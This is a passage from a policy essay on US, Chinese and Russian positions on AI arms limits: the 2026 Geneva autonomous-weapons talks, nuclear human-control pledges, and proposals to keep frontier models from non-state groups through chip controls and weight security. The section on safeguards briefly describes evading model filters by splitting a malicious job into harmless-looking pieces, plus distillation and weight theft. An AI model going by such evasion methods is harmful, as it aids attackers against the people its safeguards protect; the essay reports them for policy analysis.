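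He blames the great powers' own failings. In his view, Russia's army is corrupt and slow to learn, and the Pentagon lacked both large numbers of cheap drones and the software to control them. He thinks the United States could have protected the Gulf's oil facilities, and perhaps kept the Strait of Hormuz open, with tens of thousands of coordinated drones a day. He may be right, but his forecast is untested because no major power has yet fought that way.

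Ukraine's experience supports Ferguson's point about scale. By his figures, it makes and uses 10,000 to 20,000 drones a day, and it hit 180,000 Russian military targets in May 2026. The target count comes from Ukraine's commander, who has reason to advertise success. No militia could sustain attacks on that scale. Ukraine has 40 million people, an arms industry and rich allies, and Iran has a large arms industry. So far, then, the winners have been middle-sized states rather than the cartels and terrorists Tegmark worries about or the superpowers Ferguson expects to dominate.

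Both wars are also imperfect tests because most of the drones are not autonomous weapons. Choussat explains that human pilots steer most of the small attack drones in Ukraine by radio or fibre-optic cable, with software taking over only for the last stretch. According to activists cited in *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by KSL, drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts but are not yet widespread. They may soon be, because jamming a pilot's radio signal does not stop a drone that makes its own decisions. Tegmark also saw the attraction of autonomy in 2017, when he asked who would win a dogfight between an autonomous drone and one waiting for instructions from the other side of the world.

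Choussat thinks that autonomous drones will do little for great powers, which already have nuclear weapons, and much more for rogue states that want a deterrent. A great power that believed this should want a ban, but the United States has responded to cheap drones by ordering more of them. In December 2025 the Pentagon published a plan to raise production to 300,000 by 2027, while Ukraine expected to make 10 million in 2026. China's manufacturers may make 8 to 15 million this year, although many are presumably for civilians.

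For now, autonomous weapons look more like submarines, which major powers kept, than biological weapons, which they agreed to ban. Powerful states can refuse to give up a weapon even when it could hurt them badly. American officers wanted submarines even after seeing what German ones had done to Britain.

In the earlier numerical example, the strong state had D = 20, U = 4 and M = 3, so it would accept a ban if r was above 0.35. If its army comes to depend on the weapon and U rises to 12, r has to exceed 0.75. If U stays at 4 but Scharre is right that a ban would stop very little, so that r is only 0.2, the state still refuses, because rD is 4 and U + M is 7. Russell and Tegmark's argument requires D to be large, r to be fairly large and U to stay small.

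### A ban on only the smallest weapons

In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons to his house in Boston. They discussed a compromise modelled on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles under 400 grams but not artillery. States would ban autonomous weapons below some minimum weight and explosive charge. This would rule out swarms of tiny anti-personnel drones but let the major powers keep developing autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. Russell had told Breaking Defense that autonomous tanks did not worry him much, since they were mainly for wars between major powers.

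The compromise would cut U and leave most of D in place, so it suits the strong states better than a full ban. Russell feared that governments would be accepting the principle that machines may decide whom to kill, that manufacturers would keep pressing for smaller weapons, and that a black market would grow.

The Ukraine war has made it harder to get states to accept the compromise. In 2019 few armies used small anti-personnel drones. By Ferguson's count, Ukraine made more than 800,000 successful drone strikes in 2025, a third of them against Russian personnel. The usual attack drone carries about a kilogram of explosive, so a ban limited to drones with much smaller charges would still allow it. Lamberth and Scharre observed that a weapon may be easier to ban before armies depend on it. That opportunity may remain for the tiniest drones, but it has probably passed for the ones that now dominate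 the front.

### Five days in Geneva

The CCW's members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired their expert group, told Reuters (2026) that technology would overtake them if they waited. On 4 September the group adopted its final report by consensus. It had agreed on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations (2026) transcript, leaving open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The Seventh Review Conference, due in November, would have to decide whether to start negotiations.

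On 22 October, 50 states led by Ireland called for an expert group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and deliver a draft protocol that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama also proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. The proposal that attracted the most support during the conference gave negotiators until 2028.

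On Monday 16 November, Russia blocked adoption of the agenda for talks on autonomous weapons in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). By midweek, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Its worldwide count was 130, with only about a dozen countries opposed (Edwards, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, 2026).

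The text then grew weaker in stages, which Løvold followed from the corridors.

| Time | What the text proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
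| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, including prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" an instrument by consensus |

By two in the morning, the majority had already given up any promise that the result would be binding. Russia still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. Its chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. The wording mattered because a mandate to negotiate prohibitions implies that there will be some, whereas states can fulfil a mandate to elaborate an instrument by agreeing on a list of good practices.

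According to Jurist, the expert group will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) also reported that the rules could be binding or optional. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a significant achievement but conceded that people might see the glass as half empty. Secretary-General Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin by the end of 2026.

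### What the governments wanted

The United States preferred voluntary norms, with each state applying its own controls under existing law. It has had its own controls since 2012, when the Pentagon adopted a directive that regulates autonomous weapons without banning them and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In Geneva, American delegates also suggested taking five years to agree on a mandate.

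Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons and that talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Israel also considers existing law sufficient, according to *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (Le Poidevin, 2026).

That argument does not address Tegmark's worry, because humanitarian law governs how armies conduct attacks, for example by requiring them to spare civilians, but does not stop anyone from producing a lawful weapon by the million or selling it. Tegmark adds that anyone who doubts an enemy would obey a ban has little reason to trust that enemy to program its weapons to obey the laws of war. Still, the argument makes sense for a government that wants to keep the weapon, because relying on existing law adds no new restrictions.

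China was more accommodating, at least in public. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) reports that The Guardian listed China with Iran among the countries that expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. China's delegation had already said in 2018 that it wanted a protocol against using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not against developing them. A later Chinese paper defined such weapons as unacceptable only if they could not be switched off once launched. Hardly any army wants a weapon like that, so China could support a protocol while giving up almost nothing. Because Russia objected, nobody tested how much more China would accept.

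Accounts of the American role differ. Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was stalling in bad faith while the US delegates sought a consensus text. Løvold describes Russia and the US as gradually weakening the text together. Both accounts may be accurate, since a delegation can easily be constructive when another is certain to object. The positions of France and Germany are also unclear. On 6 November the Guardian listed them among the 50 states calling for a strict mandate, but on 21 November it listed them among the countries that resisted a new law and preferred a non-binding agreement.

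### Votes and summits

Resolutions on autonomous weapons pass easily in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In December 2023 the Assembly adopted its first by 152 votes to 4. The United States voted for it, Russia voted against it, and China abstained. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a stronger text with 156 votes in favour, and both the United States and Russia voted against it. The text called on the CCW's members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The American vote changed after the Trump administration took office, but the resolution had also moved closer to calling for a treaty.

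Russell predicted in 2022 that diplomacy would move to the UN General Assembly because a majority there can start treaty talks. Løvold reached a similar conclusion after the Geneva talks. Like the landmine ban, such a treaty would probably have many members but not the countries with the largest armies.

A separate series of summits on military AI more broadly has produced only voluntary declarations. The United States and China both endorsed the first, at The Hague in 2023. China declined to endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present signed, but neither the United States nor China did.

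Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* suggests that Washington feared losing its freedom to develop and deploy military AI quickly and did not want to write rules together with China, though these are an analyst's inferences. The refusal is a difficult case for the condition, since a voluntary declaration without inspections has an M of zero and a very small U. But the benefits of signing were also small, because the declaration could hardly have changed what a rival did, which puts r close to zero, and the Trump administration evidently saw little prestige in signing.

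### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima. The White House announced that they had affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese foreign ministry's account included the same commitment.

In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same. China did so six months later. Russia did not, and it inherited a Soviet system, known as Perimeter, for launching a retaliatory strike even if an attack kills its leaders.

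Tegmark's book uses two incidents to argue for keeping a human in military decisions. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine decided to fire a nuclear torpedo at American ships. Three officers had to agree, and one refused. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed that the United States would not attack with so few and reported a false alarm. The system had misidentified sunlight on clouds, detected by a satellite, as rocket engines.

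Petrov's case also shows a gap in the Lima statement, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Under it, either country could let AI run the warning systems and summarise their findings for the president. A human would still decide, perhaps within minutes, based on the AI's conclusions. Neither government can check the other's arrangements, because command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

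### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, while delegates in Geneva were still arguing over the autonomous weapons text. The next day Treasury Secretary Bessent described their understanding on CNBC, and Reuters reported his remarks in the article that AsiaOne published. Bessent calls AI "SI", for "super intelligence". He gave three versions:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
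- "SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version would cover every military decision that AI makes, down to a single drone's choice of target. Taken literally, it would rule out autonomous weapons, which the United States was defending in Geneva that week. The other two versions cover only major actions, and the third covers only the launch of those actions. Bessent's account is consistent with American policy only if one of the narrower versions is correct.

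The Reuters article quotes no Chinese official, so it does not show that Beijing would describe the understanding the same way. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting, American delegates in Geneva said only that Trump and Xi had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. The Lima statement is much firmer evidence of a shared position because both governments published the same point.

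Bessent did not define a major operation or say what counts as human involvement. The Guardian cited media reports that the US military aims to make 1,000 AI-assisted targeting decisions an hour. One officer approving them all would have 3.6 seconds for each. If a hundred officers split the work, each would have six minutes per decision. Both arrangements involve a human, but only the second gives officers time to notice a mistake.

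Even a careful officer may rely too much on an automated system. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* misread a confusing display and mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter. The captain approved the shot, and all 290 people on the airliner died. Tegmark cites the case as an example of a human in control who trusted an automated system too much.

### Why one limit moved and the other did not

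The condition accounts for most of the difference. For nuclear weapons, U is close to zero because no president or party leader wants software to start a nuclear war for them, and a rule against it also protects their authority. M is zero because there are no inspections. D is the risk that a rival's machine starts a nuclear war by mistake, which is unlikely but would be catastrophic. Because U and M are so small, even a tiny r satisfies the condition.

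The Shenzhen understanding has the same structure as long as "major" and "involved" remain vague. A clear definition could raise U, for example by requiring officers to spend a minimum time on each target. Verification would raise M.

A ban on autonomous weapons would require the United States and Russia to give up a capability that both are building up. It would also be hard to verify, because the autonomy is in the software. Russia is fighting a war in which jamming makes autonomy increasingly valuable. It has refused even to negotiate, which is consistent with expecting that value to keep rising.

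Moral objections explain the difference less well. The most common one is that a machine should never decide to kill a human being, and it applies at least as strongly to a drone hunting soldiers as to a missile launch that a leader has to approve anyway. Some officers share this objection. In 2017 Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress that he did not think it reasonable to put robots in charge of taking human life. If moral objections decided policy, the United States should at least have accepted talks on autonomous weapons. But they may have helped the nuclear pledge, since few leaders would want to publicly defend letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons.

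| Limit | Position of the major powers | Uptake | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on autonomous weapons | US and Russia refuse; China accepts a narrow version | None | – |
| Human judgment over autonomous weapons | US directive only | Own policy | Hard for outsiders to judge |
| CCW mandate for 2027–28 | All members accepted it | None, since it limits nothing | – |
| Declaration at the Spanish summit | US and China declined | Joint statement by other states | – |
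| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | US and China agreed; Russia did not | Joint statement | No known breach, but nobody can check |
| Human involvement in major operations, 2026 | US account of an agreement with China | Joint statement at most | Too vague to judge |

The higher grades for human control do not mean that the United States and China have given anything up. In Shenzhen they seem to have agreed not to do something that neither was planning. The agreement may still be useful if it leads them to compare procedures or tell each other when an AI system malfunctions, which their planned channel for AI incidents might allow. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If they put the understanding in writing there, that would at least settle whether it covers every military decision that AI makes or only the major ones.

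## Will they agree to keep the most capable AI models from weaker states and non-state groups?

On 14 May 2026, during President Trump's visit to Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States and China would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get ahold of these models". Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reproduces the interview. Of the possible AI limits, this is the closest to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because its sponsors would keep the models they denied to everyone else. The sponsors' U in the condition r × D > U + M should therefore be close to zero, so the two governments should find this easier to agree on than limits on their own militaries.

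### What the limit would deny

Governments worry most about models helping with pathogens and cyberattacks. Someone who has read how to grow a dangerous organism may still fail for lack of laboratory experience, and a model could supply the practical advice that published papers leave out. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because the company could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. Most evidence on the pathogen risk still comes from tests of what models know, and a model that does well on a virology exam may not be able to guide an amateur through months of laboratory work.

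The evidence on cyberattacks is better, because the attacks are already happening. A model can search software for flaws, write code that exploits one, test it and move on to the next target. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software flaws and that it would not release the model to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first. The project has grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries (MacCarthy and Schonander 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Brookings Institution commentary). None of them is Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access.

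Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that cyberattacks had risen markedly since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate had risen roughly eightfold. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, but nobody has counted how many.

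The British agency also said that the attacks were faster and cheaper versions of familiar ones, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. D, the expected harm, is therefore real but moderate. It would be much larger if the same attackers had a model that could find flaws nobody had yet repaired.

### Five ways to deny it

A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen questions and answers with a second model, and close the accounts of people who keep trying. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, is a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about hacking and biology. Such filters fail when a request looks innocent, because someone testing his own network asks for much the same help as an intruder, and an attacker can split a job into harmless-looking pieces. Hackers did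 this in 2025, when they used Claude to automate parts of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Anthropic blamed Beijing for the campaign, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*.

A developer can also remove dangerous material from a model's training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents relevant to biological weapons. Later attempts to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge were much less successful than attempts on models that had only been trained to refuse. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a connected search engine.

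The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33, so filtering removed only about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made. The method probably works less well for hacking than for germs, because much of hacking is ordinary programming skill, which no company wants to remove.

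The simplest measure is to keep a model's weights private, but this fails as soon as another company publishes a model that is nearly as good.

The developer must also keep anyone from stealing the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2024) describes 38 distinct ways to steal them, from bribing employees to breaking into the building. Companies can give fewer people and machines access, and limit how much data can leave the servers. But competitors can also imitate a model without touching its weights, by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. This is called distillation, and in April 2026 the White House accused China of doing it on an industrial scale.

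Finally, governments can track chips by licensing exports, inspecting data centres, and requiring chips to report their location. One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a trusted server. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within ten milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Tracking does not stop a customer abroad from renting a chip over the internet. It can keep a small group from building a dangerous model, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips. But it does little to stop the group from using a model that somebody else has published, because a single rented server can run most large open-weight models.

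### It takes only one publisher

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so attackers can choose the best one available. The relevant gap is therefore between the best open-weight model and the best closed one. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that this gap was about three months on 3 December, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a larger gap for hacking skills alone, but it was published a week before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

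If Epoch's figure is right, open-weight models would have reached the level Mythos showed in April around October or November. The organisations in Project Glasswing had about half a year to repair their software.

Raschka's figures also show the effect a ban on publishing weights would have, assuming no third country's model falls between the two he names.

| Who stops publishing | Best new model left to download | Months behind |
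|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| The United States alone | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |
| China alone | Ergo | 6 |
| Both | One from a third country | More than 6 |

Copies already downloaded would stay in circulation, so the gap would reach these figures only as newer models came out. An American ban alone would change almost nothing for attackers. A Chinese ban alone would set them back by about three months, and China would bear the losses. r is small for either country acting alone and becomes large only if both impose bans and keep others from taking their place.

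### Treating chips like uranium

The best-known plan for AI non-proliferation is in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then headed Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They expect the major powers to use threats of sabotage to deter each other from seeking AI dominance. Against "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states), they propose three kinds of control, each copied from existing controls on weapons of mass destruction.

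Compute security is modeled on controls for uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons. Governments would know where every high-end chip is, monitor shipments, report suspicious ones to allies and check that owners scrap their old chips. New firmware (the software built into the chip) would let chips report their location. Information security means guarding model weights as governments guard other secrets. AI security is modeled on companies that make DNA to order and refuse orders for known pathogens. AI companies would know who their customers are, and detect and block malicious use.

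Hendrycks and colleagues sort the tasks into "tame" ones, which engineers can solve, and "wicked" ones, which need continual adjustment. Training a model to refuse harmful requests and adding location reporting to chips are tame. Getting countries to coordinate, catching smugglers and stopping disloyal employees are wicked. This seems right, and it means the difficulties are largely political.

It is plausible that all nations want to keep powerful AI from terrorists, but less plausible that they all want to keep it from pariah states. Washington treats North Korea and Iran as pariahs, while China and Russia trade with both and now obstruct sanctions against them. The protocol Bessent described would avoid this disagreement because it is limited to "non-state actors".

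The comparison with uranium fits chips better than it fits models.

| | Enriched uranium | Germs | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | A few countries with large plants | Many laboratories | A few factories | A few companies, at great cost |
| Can a holder copy it? | No | Yes, by growing more | No | Yes, for almost nothing |
| Can inspectors count it? | Yes, by weight | Hardly | Yes, unless smuggled | Not after publication |
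| How much an attacker needs | About 25 kilograms for a bomb | A small sample | One server to run a model | One download |

A frontier model is thus about as hard to build as nuclear fuel, and as easy to copy as anthrax is to grow. Controls work best before a developer publishes the weights, while only a few identifiable companies hold them. The nuclear system could tolerate some leakage because stolen material can't be copied, whereas a single leaked model can supply everyone.

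### Why Chinese companies give their models away

Almost all of China's leading models are open-weight. Companies that publish weights win users who would hesitate to send their data to a Chinese server, and those users then build products on Chinese technology. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper report in The Wire China that 41 per cent of the models people download from Hugging Face, the main Western site for sharing them, come from Chinese companies, although China blocks the site. Beijing also sees open models as a way to modernise its industry and soften the effect of American chip controls, since people run downloaded models on their own hardware.

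For China, then, a ban on publishing weights would have a large U, even though the state would lose no weapon. The American loss would be smaller, since the strongest American models are already closed. The terms would be the same for both countries but would burden China more, much as the 1899 declaration on expanding bullets burdened Britain. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see pressure for such a limit as a backdoor attempt to hold back Chinese AI. They also note that Washington has no such limit to offer in return. The Trump administration praised open models for their "geostrategic value" in its July 2025 AI Action Plan.

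Loke and Casper are more hopeful, because researchers anywhere can download an open-weight model and check whether it meets a standard. Neither government would have to trust the other or admit inspectors. This largely avoids Coe and Vaynman's problem of inspections that reveal too much, because M is close to zero. American officials already test DeepSeek's models this way. A Chinese think tank with government ties has tested 15 leading Chinese coding models for misuse and other risks, which suggests that Beijing takes the danger seriously too. Loke and Casper propose that experts from both countries meet regularly and work towards shared standards for high-risk open models.

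Checking a model's weights after publication is too late, because nobody can recall the model if it fails. A useful standard would require tests before publication, when only the company has the weights, so one side would have to trust the other or inspect its laboratories. Better verification also won't change Beijing's mind if it refuses limits on open models because it would lose influence.

Loke and Casper's best argument is that if attackers used an open-weight model to cause a disaster, the public in both countries might turn against open models altogether. That risk would give a Chinese government that wanted to protect its companies' strategy a reason to accept modest limits now. Moonshot's decision to filter its training data is consistent with such caution, although the company acted alone and still published the weights on 4 November.

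### Chip controls aimed at the other sponsor

*Superintelligence Strategy* says the major powers should work together to deny chips to terrorists. In practice, Washington denies advanced chips mainly to China. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the industry analyst Paul Triolo traces this policy to researchers who worried about misuse of AI and suggested around 2018 that governments could control it through computing hardware. By 2022, American officials had come to see China as the main potential misuser, and that October they imposed the first sweeping controls on chip exports to it.

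Triolo thinks this was a mistake that has cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars and blocked any global AI safety system, which could not work without China. His cost estimate is hard to check, since nobody knows what the companies would have sold otherwise. He is more convincing on the political effect. The United States and the Soviet Union could work together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because neither depended on the other for uranium. China still depends on American chip designs, and it has little reason to help guard a supply that Washington is trying to cut off from it.

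The Commerce Department tightened the controls again on 16 November, days before the Shenzhen summit, by announcing a rule that reaches overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Advanced chips now need a licence if they are in data centres that supply significant computing power to such companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Bessent told CNBC afterwards that remote access "has been curtailed".

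Moonshot had relied on rented chips. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said that if it lost them entirely, it would expect a year or more between major releases, twice as long as now. The rule may therefore do more to slow the best open-weight models than anything the two governments have discussed. But it does so by slowing a competitor, and terrorists could still download American models like Ergo. Chip controls also make open models more valuable to China, much as a 1922 cap on battleships made submarines more valuable to France.

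Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, wants much tighter export controls and argues that they need not prevent cooperation on safety. Bessent goes further and thinks that China came to talks because of the American lead. He told CNBC in May that keeping that lead was "of utmost importance", David Lawder reported for Reuters.

### Hackers who work for governments

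Neither government would have to give up its own cyber weapons under a non-proliferation rule, which keeps U low. Both are testing what frontier models can do in an attack, and the US National Security Agency, which spies on foreign networks, is testing Mythos, according to Axios. But exempting state cyber weapons makes "non-state" hard to define. Files leaked in 2024 showed that i-Soon, a private Chinese company, hacked foreign targets under contract to the police and other state agencies. A rule against non-state groups could cover or exempt i-Soon, depending on who interpreted it.

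Russia is outside these bilateral talks. It has no frontier model to withhold, but it has long been a base for hacking gangs that attack Western companies, and it usually leaves them alone if they avoid Russian targets. Since anyone there can download Chinese and American open models, Moscow could gain from AI-assisted hacking without joining any agreement.

### What became of the protocol

Bessent's announcement in May remains the fullest description of the protocol. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed only that the two presidents had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, and the White House had not formally announced the dialogue. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to put on guardrails while competing.

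Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but Quartz (2026) reported that officials were still choosing dates and participants well into the summer. China wanted technical talks this time. Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, told Axios that Beijing had used the earlier round under President Biden mainly to gather information about the United States and had often sent diplomats without technical expertise. On the American side, no single institution is clearly responsible for testing models, let alone for talking with China about them, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

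In September, US-China talks shifted from keeping models away from outsiders to warning each other of accidents. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that negotiators in New York proposed a notification system for AI incidents that threaten national security. After Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments published nearly identical sentences establishing a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both versions, and neither mentions non-state groups. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to report.

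The next round of talks had still not taken place by 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Two days later, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said both wanted at least "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

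MacCarthy and Schonander would not call this a failure, because they want the dialogue to be a regular exchange of testing methods without bargaining, and they would leave open models and chips off the agenda. Both governments could accept that, since they would give up nothing. But exchanging methods prevents little by itself, and what attackers can get depends on open models and chips.

### China's draft export controls

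On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies have to register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

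The draft does more to protect China's lead in some technologies than to restrain hackers, who can still download what is already public. But even a simple licence requirement could let Beijing stop a new model before its weights are published online. Washington has no equivalent requirement for American open models.

### What would smaller states get?

The nuclear bargain offered civil technology to states that gave up the bomb. For AI, the obvious equivalent is to guarantee states filtered use of powerful models on American or Chinese servers if they don't seek the weights. Smaller states have reason to doubt this guarantee. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Fable and Mythos, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from the public. Washington later lifted the restriction on Fable, but in mid-July it still limited the stronger Mythos 5 to approved American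 users. The order made no exception for friendly countries, so a hospital or bank abroad that relied on the model for its defence lost it overnight.

Allies have objected to limits on their access to AI technology before. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that gave 18 close partners nearly unrestricted access to advanced chips and capped purchases by most other countries, including Poland and several other EU members. Two European commissioners responded that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and should be able to buy chips without limits. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

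Poorer countries' main objection is that others write the rules. The UN's advisory body on AI found that 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of seven prominent international AI governance initiatives (*Governing AI for Humanity*, 2024). In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese-sponsored resolution calling for help in building AI capacity and for a non-discriminatory business environment. A rule reserving the best models for two countries would be hard to reconcile with that resolution.

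China already offers weaker states open-weight models, which suit them better than a filtered service because no foreign government can switch them off. In July 2026 it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South (Asia Times, 2026). It also wants to build an alternative institution for AI governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. If Beijing joined Washington in withholding weights, it would lose this advantage over the United States, whereas the Soviet Union gave up little influence in 1968 by agreeing not to share nuclear weapons.

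Smaller states could also benefit from a limit on access to the most capable models, since many are poorly defended against hackers. They might accept one that came with early access to defensive tools, as the members of Project Glasswing had. The major powers would lose some secrecy by sharing these tools, because a tool that finds flaws in one's own software also finds them in other people's.

### How far each measure has gone

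| Measure | United States | China | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol on non-state groups | Announced it | Confirmed only a dialogue | None |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed | Joint statement, though it limits nothing |
| Safeguards on hosted models | Voluntary testing before release | Rules mainly on content | Own policy |
| Filtering training material | Left to companies | Left to companies; Moonshot did it | None by either state |
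| Limits on publishing weights | None; policy encourages it | Draft with simplified licensing | None so far |
| Securing weights against theft | Mostly left to companies | Not part of any agreement | No shared limit |
| Restricting the strongest hosted models | Ordered in June, then partly lifted | Left out of the draft controls | US own policy |
| Chip controls | Imposed on China | Their target | US own policy, binding mainly others |

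The table contains no agreement stronger than a joint statement, and its strictest entries are rules that one government imposed on people outside its borders. The low value of U predicted more agreement than this. That prediction holds for a general ban on helping terrorists, which neither government opposes, but each practical measure would require one or both governments to give something up. China would lose influence by withholding weights, the United States would lose its main means of slowing China by sharing control of chips, and both would have to give up the power to cut off smaller states if they made those states a reliable offer.

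## Will they agree to limit their own most advanced AI?

A limit on training the most capable AI models would restrict the United States most, because its companies train most of them. China would come second, and other countries would lose little. The United States could not hope to hold back its rivals more than itself, as it could with the pledge against destructive anti-satellite missile tests and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If it accepted a limit, the most likely reason would be fear of a danger that also threatens Americans, especially AI that its developers cannot control.

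### From an alert line to a halt

Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every intellectual task. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind, so an American document that uses the term may be about something as ordinary as a faulty program. The table lists the proposals from mildest to strictest.

| Proposal | What a state would give up | What others would have to check | Uptake by the US and China |
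|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Some secrecy after an accident | Nothing in advance | Separate but similar announcements, which limit nothing |
| Shared testing practice | Some knowledge of its methods | Nothing | None yet, though Washington expects an exchange |
| Cap on training compute | Any model that needs more compute | Where advanced chips are and what they do | None |
| Halt to superintelligence | The most powerful AI, perhaps for good | Chips, research and existing models | None |

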